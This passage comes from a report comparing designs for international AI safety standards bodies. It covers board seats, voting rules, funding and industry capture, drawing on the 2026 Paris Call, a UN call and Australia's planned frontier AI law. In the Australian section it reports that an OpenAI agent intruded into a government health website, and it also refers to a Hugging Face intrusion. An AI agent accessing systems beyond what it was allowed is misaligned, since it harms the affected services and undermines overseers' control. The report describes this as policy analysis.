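| AI Safety Project | Carry out technical safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory, and ITER, the fusion project |

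The designs use the health funds as models for sharing AI, and bodies in aviation, nuclear power and finance as models for setting standards. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) similarly uses aviation and shipping as examples for setting standards, and WHO as an example for helping poorer countries.

A standards body differs from a health fund in ways that matter for designs that borrow from one. Countries get vaccines from a health fund and manufacturers get sales, so each has a reason to stay even if they argue over their shares. A standards body may ask a developer to delay a profitable model, so the companies it most needs may have the best reasons to leave. Its results are also harder to measure, because it cannot count the accidents it has prevented the way a fund counts the doses it has paid for.

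Aviation standards work because countries can refuse flights from places that don't meet them. A body with seats like those on Gavi's board but no comparable pressure would give companies a vote on standards but little reason to follow them. Ho and colleagues suggest rewarding countries that join the safety regime with access to the Collaborative's AI. But the most useful systems might also be dangerous if misused, so the Collaborative might have to refuse some of the countries the reward was meant to attract.

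Ho and colleagues leave open whether only governments would run the Governance Organization. They expect it to struggle with slow procedures, reluctant states and deciding which AI systems to cover. They do not list capture by companies among these difficulties, although they would let the organization monitor compliance together with industry groups.

### FAIRR: weighted votes for governments and companies

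The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, gave more detail about voting and funding in *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*. The paper describes a forum under the G20, the group of major economies, that would work without a treaty, partly because the United States is reluctant to ratify treaties. Members would agree on standards, and national regulators would put them into effect. Its subjects would include criminal misuse, discrimination and disputes between states, so it would cover more than frontier safety.

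Under the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) plan, the G20 members would belong from the start, along with any other state that is home to a developer above a certain level of computing power, such as the United Arab Emirates. Private developers above the threshold would also be full voting members. Academics and civil society would only advise, and the plan gives foundations no role.

Under SCSP's proposal, governments together would have twice as many votes as companies. The governments' votes would be divided in proportion to how many qualifying companies each hosted, with a minimum of one vote each. SCSP does not explain how to combine the minimum with the proportional rule, how companies would divide their votes, or how large a majority a standard would need.

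Suppose there are 20 governments and six companies, four of them American and two Chinese. Each government gets one vote per company it hosts, or one vote if it hosts none. That makes 24 government votes, so the companies get half as many, or two each. Assume also that the annual budget is $60 million and that governments pay 60 per cent of it. SCSP says only that governments should pay the majority, in line with their votes, and that companies should divide the rest by market value.

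| Member | Votes | Annual payment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | $6 million |
| China | 2 | $3 million |
| 18 other governments | 1 each, 18 in total | $1.5 million each, $27 million in total |
| Six companies | 2 each, 12 in total | $24 million in total |

Each company has as many votes as China and twice as many as most governments. If a standard needs a simple majority, 19 of the 36 votes, the companies can pass one with the support of the United States, China and one other government, even if the other 17 object. If it needs two thirds, the companies and any one government can block it.

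SCSP wants the double vote to keep governments dominant and the advisers to balance the companies. These rules stop companies from passing a standard on their own, but they work much less well if the government with the most votes wants to protect its own developers. FAIRR gives the most votes to the governments with the most developers to protect. Those governments also have the most legal power over the industry, which is a reason to give them more votes. FAIRR could keep the weighted votes and also require the support of most governments, with each counted once. Companies could then no longer pass a standard with the support of only three governments, and they would gain no veto.

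SCSP also worries that private money would make FAIRR look captured, so governments would pay most of the budget. In the example, however, a company with half of the six companies' combined market value would pay $12 million, twice as much as the United States. FAIRR would lose more money if that company withdrew than if any single government did. Market value is also a rough guide to a company's role in AI. Google would pay based on the value of its whole business, including advertising, while a company that made only AI would pay much less for the same vote.

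*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a better way to handle company money, though for a small watchdog that would not write standards. Laboratories and large investors would pay a levy into an independently administered pool. The watchdog would need two years of committed funding before it published its first judgement, so no company could punish early criticism by withdrawing its money. But only participating laboratories would pay, and a laboratory could presumably leave when its commitment ended.

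FAIRR would enforce its standards by having members review each other's regulators and relying on investors to avoid countries with poor results. FATF's listings can deter investors in this way, but AI may be different because lax rules could attract developers and their investors.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, rely on trade instead. Their plan, which has two Microsoft employees among its 12 authors, would create an International AI Organization to certify countries. It would work as follows:

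1. The organisation writes minimum standards with help from national regulators, companies and academics.
2. Each country puts them into law. One option is to require licences for large models, the companies that train them and large data centres.
3. The national regulator inspects the companies.
4. The organisation checks the country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies the country if both are good enough.
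5. Participating countries refuse AI products from countries without a certificate, and may also stop selling them advanced chips.

The American aviation regulator can already do something similar by banning a country's airlines from the United States if that country's safety oversight falls short of ICAO standards. Under the AI plan, a small country without its own inspectors could ask the international organisation to inspect its companies. Countries with leading developers would inspect their own companies, which would keep most of those companies' technical secrets from foreign officials.

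Trager and colleagues also suggest making the trade ban a condition of certification, so that a country would have to enforce the rules against others to keep its own certificate. This would reduce the temptation to leave enforcement to someone else, but they warn that if one large market left, others might follow.

As evidence that this approach can work, Trager and colleagues cite a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944, when countries founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. Better aircraft probably explain much of the fall. They also report that 76 per cent of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. The compliance figures are good evidence that countries will adopt rules under outside pressure but weaker evidence that the rules work, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering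 are hard to measure.

The board of the organisation proposed by Trager and colleagues would include technical experts, civil society, and countries with and without frontier AI. Companies are not listed, but Trager and colleagues also consider a public–private partnership like Gavi, in which firms could have seats. To limit capture by industry, they point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. Its general assembly gives equal voting power to environmental, social and economic chambers, so business interests cannot outvote the other two.

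The chambers could protect the international standards from capture, but companies would still deal with their own national regulators, which may be easier to capture. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes how national AI safety institutes need close relations with developers to get access to models, which can make the institutes less willing to support tough enforcement. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes waiting periods before staff move between regulator and industry, panels with members from several groups, and in-house technical experts. The international organisation could make these protections a condition of certification, but it would still struggle to judge whether a regulator had been too lenient with a particular model, because the plan keeps most of the relevant details inside the country.

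The United States would probably fail an audit today, because its federal testing centre cannot keep a model off the market. Other countries would then have to give up American AI products or ignore their own rule. Most would probably ignore it, at least while American models remained among the best.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes barring countries without a certified system of regulation from importing the most advanced chips. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips more easily than a download, but the ban would put little pressure on the United States, which already leads the controls on chip exports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that international plans of this kind remain ideas or subjects of early negotiation, and that they depend on monitoring technology that is not yet good enough.

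### Equal representation and control of access

*Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (Bayer, 2025) describes a body in which states, companies, researchers and civil society would have equal representation. The European Union would launch it, and it would deal only with catastrophic risks. Bayer leaves out privacy and bias because she thinks governments are unlikely to agree on them. A rapid-response unit and a scientific crisis board could meet within hours of a warning.

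Companies would help regulate access to models but could not define the risk categories alone. States could veto the basic standards but not technical enforcement. To prevent capture, Bayer also proposes rotating seats, open nominations to working groups, public comment, appeals, and publication of decisions and audit results.

Equal representation would protect against companies acting alone. On a hypothetical board of 16, with four members from each group, the companies would need five allies for a majority. The researchers could provide four if they all depended on industry grants or hoped for industry jobs. The organisation would therefore need to check members' funding as well as their group, and rotating seats would not do this.

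The states' veto could help companies too. Bayer does not specify whether each state would have its own veto or whether states would use one jointly. If each had its own, a developer could block a strict standard by persuading its home government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would give the decisions to governments, starting with an executive council of the United States and China. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions, so a company would need to persuade only one of them to block a decision.

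Bayer would enforce the rules through APIs, the connections that let a customer's software use a model running on someone else's computers. The organisation would keep a registry of approved APIs for high-risk models. A developer that broke the rules could lose its place in the registry or its access keys, or appear on a public list of offenders. Bayer also suggests that ICANN create a new domain ending, .aiapi, for approved services.

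The registry could work if large customers refused to use unregistered services. The .aiapi ending would do little to enforce registration, because a developer that lost its address could offer the same model from a .com address. Bayer accepts that unregistered and private systems could escape control, and counts on the scheme's public visibility to put pressure on companies. The registry would also miss models that people download and run themselves, and dangers that arise before a model has customers, as in the Hugging Face intrusion.

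### Gavi as a model for sharing computing power

*Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, a draft from the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, proposes an alliance modeled on Gavi to help developers in poorer countries get the computing power they need to train AI models. Ho and colleagues recommended Gavi's model for the same purpose. Governments, technology companies, research institutions and civil society would share decisions, much as different groups do on Gavi's board. The draft does not give seat numbers or voting rules.

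Governments, companies and philanthropies would pay into a common fund. As at Gavi, countries that received help would pay a growing share of the cost as their economies grew. The alliance could also sell bonds backed by long-term pledges, which would let it spend the money before donors paid it.

Bonds suit computing power less well than vaccines. If donors pledged $10 million a year for ten years, the alliance could borrow somewhat less than $100 million against those pledges, because it would have to pay interest. ITS Rio cites a cost of $70 million for a three-month training run, so the loan would cover about one. A vaccine can protect a child for years, but the trained model might be out of date long before donors finished paying for it.

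To prevent capture, ITS Rio proposes transparency and an ethical framework, but no specific conflict-of-interest rule. These safeguards would be too weak for an alliance that bought computing power from the kind of companies on its board. ITS Rio borrows Gavi's mixed board but not its purchasing committee, which excludes vaccine makers and protects Gavi's money more than the mix of board seats does.

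Foundations help to fund ITS Rio's alliance. In *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, Harris and Deb (2024) propose that foundations start an institution themselves while governments are still negotiating. The interim institution would hire experts, develop good practice and help governments avoid incompatible rules. Deb worked for Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, so the plan would give more influence to institutions like the one that employed him.

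Harris and Deb estimate that American private foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes from 2018 to 2023, with about a third going to governance and policy. That is roughly $17 million a year for governance, enough for a small staff but probably too little to test frontier models regularly. Philanthropic money would let the institution start without asking developers for funds, but some foundations have stakes in AI companies. The founding donors could also choose the first staff and priorities before any government joined. If governments later took over, they could require the donors to give up their original seats and the chief executive to reapply for the job.

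## Government proposals of 2026: a UN institution and the Paris Call

In the autumn of 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of states that asked UN members to explore a new institution for frontier AI. Seven weeks later, France and several other governments signed the Paris Call, a joint declaration with AI companies. Neither group has created a standards body or agreed who would sit on one.

### The Finnish–Norwegian call

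Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the appeal on 21 September. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
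- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

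The three jobs in the last request need different powers. A small expert staff could write standards. Verification requires access to models or test results, which developers or their home governments would have to provide. To convene states in time, the institution would need an agreed threshold and a rule requiring developers to report any model that crossed it. If the threshold were the 20-point uplift in the invented cyberattack test, for example, a developer would have to report a failed test within days. The states would also have to agree beforehand whether their meeting could issue orders. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the signatories have not specified thresholds, founded an agency or created a mandatory testing regime.

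The signatories want companies to accept duties but do not offer them seats, and they do not mention foundations. They address the third request to UN member states, so the most likely result is a body run by governments, though its founders could add other members.

The first list had 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. It included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). By mid-October more than 30 countries had signed, most of them European, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026).

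No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so the signatories could found an institution there without American or Chinese consent. Making it effective without that consent would be harder, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries. The day after the launch, President Trump told the assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026).

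AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objected for a different reason. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing law instead, including laws against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Enforcement would be quicker where a law already applies, but it would not produce a common threshold on its own, because hacking laws mostly apply after an intrusion and the EU's code lets each developer define its own risk tiers.

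### What companies promised in Paris

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 politicians, company executives, researchers and civil society representatives, many of them by video. The French presidency described the result as the first declaration to combine company commitments in support of a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). AI companies had already made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but governments signed separate texts there.

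The Dutch government published the full declaration on Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The developers' promises leave them a good deal of flexibility.

| Subject | What developers promise | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | To disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | How much detail to give, and when |
| Outside testing | To support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | Whether a given model needs it, since the promise applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
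| Shutdown | To have mechanisms that can stop a model, including during training and internal use | What would trigger a shutdown |
| Internal governance | To work on clear responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight | A deadline, and who would provide the oversight |
| Open-weight models | To acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards | Any specific duty to prevent it |

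In September, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had called for mandatory testing before release. Seven weeks later, in a text they signed with the companies, they accepted testing "where appropriate". The companies' presence may explain the weaker wording, but France, which had not signed the September call, may also have wanted something milder. The shutdown promise goes further than the September call in one respect, because it covers training and internal use, the stage at which the Hugging Face intrusion began.

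Governments, researchers and developers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards and test methods. They single out cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This could make companies easier to compare, even without a common pass mark. If every developer had to report the size of its test groups and the measured uplift, outsiders could see what each one meant by "significant" help. But the signatories have not settled who decides which findings are sensitive.

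They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. The promise is strongest where an authority sets such standards. Because the American testing centre is weak, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft need to do little at home to keep the promise. They would need to do more if several governments recognised the same international standard, although the declaration is not legally binding.

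The text contains no plan for a board, a secretariat or a budget. For sharing information about incidents, the signatories agree only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". They expect the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an existing group of government testing institutes, to help make methods and results comparable.

### Who signed and who stayed away

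Official lists of the signatories differ. The French presidency named France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, according to *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, whose leaders took part in the meeting. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan as an endorser. The three may have signed slightly later, since the declaration remained open, or the Dutch list may include countries that took part without signing.

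All the lists of company signatories include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list, as reported in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), adds the Japanese company Sakana AI and four non-profits: the safety groups LawZero, SaferAI and AI Safety Connect, and the French research institute Ifri. No grant-making foundation appears on the list, so even this unusually mixed group lacked the philanthropic members that a public, philanthropic and industry body would need.

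The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part in the meeting. The French presidency's list of participants included nobody representing the EU, even though the European Commission enforces the most detailed rules on frontier AI and its president had signed the September call. A common framework drawn up without regard to the EU's code could leave developers with two sets of tests.

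Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power, and notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents, but that promises had failed before without regulators to follow them up. These criticisms are fair, because the text has no deadlines, penalties or means of checking compliance. The repository offers one early test of these promises, because outsiders will be able to see which signatories have contributed to it.

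Canada's part in the declaration also shows why a board should look beyond its members' formal categories. Canada signed alongside Cohere, in which it plans to invest $1.6 billion, and LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's organisation. According to Karadeglija, Canada is also putting $150 million into Bengio's work on safer AI. A board with constituencies would probably count the three as a government, a company and a civil society group, although the government was helping to fund the other two.

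### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

A new UN institution could build on two AI bodies that the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments discuss policy with companies, researchers and civil society.

The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The UN Secretary-General recommends them after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. The panel's founding resolution allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation and excludes UN employees. A developer could therefore have at most two employees on the panel, wherever they lived, which is a better safeguard than ISO's national delegations offer.

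Panel members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. Disclosure is important because the field is small. Bengio, for example, co-chairs the panel, leads LawZero and helped to write the EU's code. He has plenty of relevant expertise, and the panel does not vote on rules or award contracts. If the UN turned the panel into a standards body, its members would also need rules on when to stay out of a decision, since several might have worked on competing drafts.

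The General Assembly told the panel to produce assessments that inform policy without prescribing it. The panel can therefore report that a test predicts dangerous behaviour poorly, but it cannot require developers to use a better one. The Global Dialogue cannot adopt binding standards either. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, and each government decides what to do in its own country.

Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, led the work on safety at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they report that 170 countries took part, but that scientists and diplomats work separately, with no structured way to talk to each other. They want a formal channel from the panel to the negotiators before the next dialogue, in May 2027.

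Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also want the UN to assemble a common baseline from existing texts, including the G7's code of conduct, the Seoul commitments and technical standards from ISO and the American standards agency. Countries could use it to see which rules they lack. Compiling it would be quicker than drafting new rules, but the existing texts let developers set most thresholds, and so would the baseline. To help poorer countries take part, the two propose a trust fund like the one that supports the UN's climate panel. Foundations could pay into it without getting a vote on the standards.

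### One institution, a small group or a network?

Governments that want common standards disagree about how to organise the work. A single UN institution could give every country a say and create one place to report that a model had crossed a threshold, but it would have to satisfy states with very different interests. Some states already worry about bodies duplicating each other's work. When the Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, many members said the Council's work should not encroach on other UN agencies, according to an article in IPS Journal by a former chief of staff at the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries.

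IPS Journal's contributor still wants an international body, but one that governments set up quickly to do a specific job. Her examples are the International Energy Agency, which governments created after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and FATF, which they created in 1989 to fight money laundering. She would give the AI body an independent technical team and borrow a rule from the OECD's anti-bribery work, where members approve assessments of each country by "consensus minus one". With 20 members, a government that wanted to protect its own developers could not block a critical report about its country unless another member joined it.

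She also thinks it would be hard in practice to choose who represents each country. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, brings together officials with roughly the same responsibilities. Few AI officials have such counterparts in other countries. A safety institute may understand the models but have no power to punish a company, while the ministry with that power may lack technical staff. Each country could send one person from the institute and one from the ministry, who would share a single vote.

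Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has raised the idea of a "technology stability" board with other leaders. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. That board coordinates finance ministries, central banks and regulators without a treaty or binding powers, and commercial banks have no seats on it. No design for Carney's board has been made public, so it is unclear whether AI companies would have seats.

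Britain and Canada have started with a smaller arrangement. In October they agreed to work on compatible AI security standards and identify priorities for common international ones, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). They will share sensitive information partly through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Such channels make it easier to discuss dangerous test results, but most countries that signed the September call would not have access.

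On 1 December Carney welcomed a further plan from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. Burnham has asked the UK's AI Security Institute to work with industry on new international standards and to offer its expertise to other countries, according to El Balad's *كندا*. He also promised to make AI a top priority when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Working through the institute may be the quickest way to get a draft, because it already tests frontier models and knows the developers. But if other governments join only after Britain and the companies have agreed on the main tests, they will have the same complaint about Britain that Nguyen and colleagues expect them to have about an American body. Britain could avoid this by inviting other countries' institutes into the drafting group from the start.

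Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet governance specialist, supports the Finnish–Norwegian demands for testing and common standards, but he doubts that a new central institution is the right way to meet them and prefers a network. He thinks the more urgent problem is that too few organisations outside the companies can test and challenge a frontier model. A central institution without its own expertise would depend on the companies for evidence, as governments do now.

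Komaitis draws on the history of internet security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was chaotic. An American coordination centre followed, but it did not become a world authority. Countries, companies and universities formed their own response teams, and from 1990 an international forum helped them share lessons. AI safety institutes could develop in the same way. An institute in Nairobi might find failures in local languages that a Californian tester would miss, and common methods would let an institute in London repeat the test.

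He would give the groups different roles rather than equal seats. Governments would set rules, companies would provide access and technical information, independent institutes would test models, and civil society would raise questions about rights and harms. This would avoid some of the problems with company votes, because a developer could not outvote an institute's findings. The developer could still refuse to give the institute access to the model.

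The internet comparison has limits, some of which Komaitis acknowledges. AI is far more concentrated than the internet was, and nothing technical forces a developer to follow common standards. Even the internet needs some central coordination from ICANN. The network would need common test methods, a way to accredit institutes, and a way to resolve conflicting results, such as when an institute in London passes a model and one in Nairobi fails it. A small standards body could do that work while leaving the testing to the institutes. It would need far fewer staff and much less secrecy than a central inspectorate, but members would still have to agree on its votes and budget.

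### Australia and the route into law

Whichever form governments choose, Australia may offer a way to give international standards legal force. On 10 November its government announced plans for mandatory safety and security rules for frontier AI companies that operate in the country, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". The law firm Piper Alderman, in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

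1. maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
2. identify and manage serious risks;
3. allow independent evaluation of their models;
4. notify the government rapidly of incidents;
5. publish and maintain safety and security frameworks;
6. respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

The plan followed an intrusion by an OpenAI agent into a government health website, including a portal for Medicare statistics. The government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. One is to consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and another is to explore limits on how the authorities could use a company's voluntary disclosures against it. Such limits could encourage companies to report early, but if they were too broad, a careless developer could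 avoid punishment by reporting itself first.

Australia's AI Safety Institute would advise the regulator as global standards developed, so an international body could influence Australian rules through that advice. Suppose the body adopted the cyberattack test. Australian law could require independent evaluation, and the regulator could name that test as the accepted method. A developer that refused to take it would then face an Australian penalty, even though the international body could not impose fines.

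The government has not yet published a draft law. It still has to define a frontier AI company, a serious risk and a reportable incident, and to decide how much access evaluators will get. If the law refers to international standards, the government will also have to decide whether new versions apply automatically. Automatic adoption would keep the rules current but could let a foreign board on which companies vote change Australian law. Approving each version separately, as the EU does with accounting standards, would keep Parliament in control but take longer.

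Australia is also a small market, so a developer might withdraw a model instead of complying. Withdrawing would be much less attractive if several of the September signatories required the same test, because the developer would pay for the test only once but would lose sales in all those countries by refusing it.

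## Seats, votes and money compared

Before legislators in a country such as Australia write an international standard into law, they will want to know who voted for it and who paid for the work. The table compares nine existing arrangements and Hassabis's plan on these points. For Gavi, the Global Fund and CEPI, "rules" means funding policies and grant conditions, because none of the three writes safety standards.

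| Body | Who sits | Who votes | Who adopts the rules | Who pays | What makes the rules binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gavi | Governments, UN agencies, the Gates Foundation, vaccine makers, civil society, researchers, independent members | All 27 together; vaccine makers have 2 votes | The board | Mostly donor governments and the Gates Foundation | Grant and purchase agreements |
| Global Fund | Governments, NGOs, affected communities, one company seat, one foundation seat | Two groups of ten; a motion needs two thirds of each | The board | Governments and private donors, through pledges | Grant agreements |
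| CEPI | Eight independent members, four investors | All 12 together | The board | Governments and foundations | Funding agreements with vaccine developers |
| ICH | Regulators and industry associations | Both on the first draft, only regulators on the final text | Regulators | Members, through fees | Regulators' power to refuse a medicine |
| IFRS Foundation | Experts on two standards boards, with Trustees and a Monitoring Board above them | The experts | The expert boards | Public authorities, accounting firms, buyers of publications | National law |
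| ICANN | 16 directors | The directors; governments advise | The board | Registries and registrars | Contracts, and control of the root zone |
| FINRA | Public and industry governors, with a public majority | All governors | The board, usually with SEC approval | Brokers, through compulsory fees | American law |
| Frontier Model Forum | Employees of six developers | Those six | The Forum | Members, through fees | Nothing beyond the conditions of membership |
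| EU code of practice | No board; independent chairs led the drafting | No company vote | The Commission and member states | The EU | The AI Act, though a company may comply in another way |
| Hassabis's plan | Independent experts, industry, government, open-source developers | Not specified | Not specified | Mostly the industry | At first nothing, later access to the American market |

TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that independent technical experts would have a majority on Hassabis's board, though his own text gives no seat numbers. The table omits the Paris Call and SAFA because nobody has published a board, a voting rule or a budget for either.

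Companies do not have the final say over the safety or accounting rules they must follow. Regulators adopt the ICH's guidelines, independent experts adopt accounting standards, and the SEC can reject most of what FINRA's board proposes. No government backs ICANN, but the registries and registrars do not control its board either. Companies dominate only at the Frontier Model Forum, which cannot make anyone follow its guidance. Ten cases are too few to prove a rule, but a simple explanation is that governments that give a body legal force expect to control how it uses that force.

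Companies and foundations could still have seats on a body with binding rules. The voting rule would determine whether they could veto decisions or only argue their case.

### Five voting rules for the same 20 seats

Suppose a board has seven seats for governments, five for independent experts and civil society, four for foundations and four for AI companies. Everyone attends, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

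| Rule | Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block | What the four companies need in order to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 11 of 20 | 10 | Six allies |
| Two thirds of the board | 14 of 20 | 7 | Three allies |
| Two blocs of ten, two thirds of each | 7 in each bloc | 4 in one bloc | No allies |
| Two blocs of ten, a majority of each | 6 in each bloc | 5 in one bloc | One ally |
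| Governments alone, by two thirds | 5 of 7 | 3 | Three governments |

Under a simple majority, the governments and experts can adopt a standard with their 12 votes. The companies and foundations together have eight votes, two fewer than they need to block it.

Under the two-thirds rule, those 12 votes are two short of the 14 needed. If the companies oppose the standard, its supporters need two of the four foundations to pass it. The companies can block it if three foundations join them.

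With two blocs, the result depends on which members sit in each. Suppose the first bloc contains the four companies, the four foundations and two governments that fund the body, and the second contains the other five governments and the five experts and civil society members. If each bloc must supply seven votes, the four companies can block a standard that every government, expert and foundation supports. The four foundations could do the same. The Global Fund uses this rule without giving companies a veto, but only because its donor group has a single company seat.

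GCERF, a fund with a similar mix of members, considered a milder version. Its founders planned to put donors, companies and foundations in one group and recipient countries and NGOs in the other, with a majority needed in each. According to GCERF's *Governance Documents Part 1* (2015), the secretariat then proposed starting with a simple majority of all voting members present, "for the sake of simplicity". On the 20-seat board, that change would raise the number of allies the companies need from one to six and remove the other bloc's veto.

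Founders who give companies a veto may find it hard to take back. The Global Fund's board can amend its bylaws at any time, but an amendment, like any other motion, needs two thirds of each group. On an AI board with the same rule, the four companies could block any attempt to reduce their power. The founders could avoid this by letting only governments amend the voting rules.

If governments alone adopt standards, the companies can argue their case in committee but cannot veto them. Three of the seven governments can still block a standard under the two-thirds rule, so a developer might ask its home government to find two allies. Amodei has proposed a more direct form of public control that would not need company votes. In a June essay, according to TechCentral, he called for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models.

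How easily members can block a standard also depends on whether the threshold is a fixed number of votes or a share of those taking part. Suppose the companies must stay out of a vote because of a conflict of interest, leaving 16 members. If the rule still requires 14 votes, any three of them can block the standard. If it requires two thirds of those taking part, 11 votes are enough to pass it and six are needed to block it.

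### Do foundations count as independent?

Suppose the founders of the 20-seat board announce that 16 of its members are independent of the industry. This is true only if the foundations have no large stake in an AI developer. If three of the four foundations do, seven members could lose money because of a strict standard, enough to block it under the two-thirds rule. The company seats alone account for only four votes, well short of a veto.

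Moving the foundations to the other bloc would not solve the problem. The first bloc might then have four companies and six governments, while the second might have four foundations, five experts and one government. The companies could still block a standard in the first bloc, and the foundations could block it in the second, where the public might mistake them for its own representatives.

All three health funds treat foundations as funders with interests of their own. Gavi separates the Gates Foundation's seat from its independent seats, CEPI counts its non-profit funder among the investors, and the Global Fund puts private foundations in the donor group.

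Gavi lets the Gates Foundation take part in commercially sensitive decisions but excludes vaccine makers from them. This is reasonable because the foundation does not sell vaccines. A foundation with most of its endowment in one AI developer would be more like a vaccine maker, and should not see a rival developer's test results.

A foundation with shares in an AI developer would have a conflict of interest, because its endowment would grow with the company's value. Some foundations might object that they have no shareholders and exist to do good. International organisations made a similar argument at Gavi, where Klabbers found a common view among them that only an organisation that could make a profit could have a conflict of interest. A foundation with such shares would have a conflict even under that narrow definition.

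In the worst case, the companies and foundations vote together and cast eight votes. But a foundation with a stake in one developer may welcome a strict rule that costs rivals more than it costs that developer, and its trustees may put safety ahead of the endowment. Foundations with different holdings may also vote against each other. The body's founders cannot know in advance how the foundations will vote, so they should check how the voting rule would work if the foundations sided with the companies.

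The same check would be useful for Hassabis's plan. An independent majority on a board of 20 means at least 11 members. If four of those 11 came from foundations with large stakes in AI companies, the majority would depend on them.

### Money from states, fees and gifts

A member with few votes can still have a lot of influence if the body cannot operate without its money. How much influence it has depends on whether it can stop paying and what it would lose by doing so.

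States can pay large sums for many years, but a new government may cancel what the last one promised. The health funds therefore link votes to payment. Under the process The Global Fund (2018) describes, a new public donor joins a voting constituency once it has given or pledged more than a set amount in two successive funding rounds. Requiring two rounds makes it harder for a donor to buy influence over a particular decision with one large payment.

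According to CEPI's *Investors Council Terms of Reference* (2022), an investor whose funding agreement expires can become an observer for six months, which the council can extend by a two-thirds vote. An observer may attend council meetings but cannot vote, take part in elections or receive board papers. A government can therefore keep attending while it waits for its parliament to approve new money.

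An AI body could copy the grace period but let a government that stopped paying keep its vote on standards and lose only its vote on the budget. This would be unfair to the governments that kept paying, but it would keep the United States involved if it withdrew its money, which matters because most of the leading developers are there.

The founders also need to decide what happens to an empty seat. Under Gavi's operating procedures, if an organisation gives up its reserved seat, the board shrinks unless the members amend the statutes to reassign it. An organisation that fails to name a representative for more than a year normally loses its seat too. If the four foundations left the 20-seat board on these terms, 16 members would remain and six could block a standard under the two-thirds rule. Without any vote to give them more power, the companies would then need two allies to block a standard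 instead of three.

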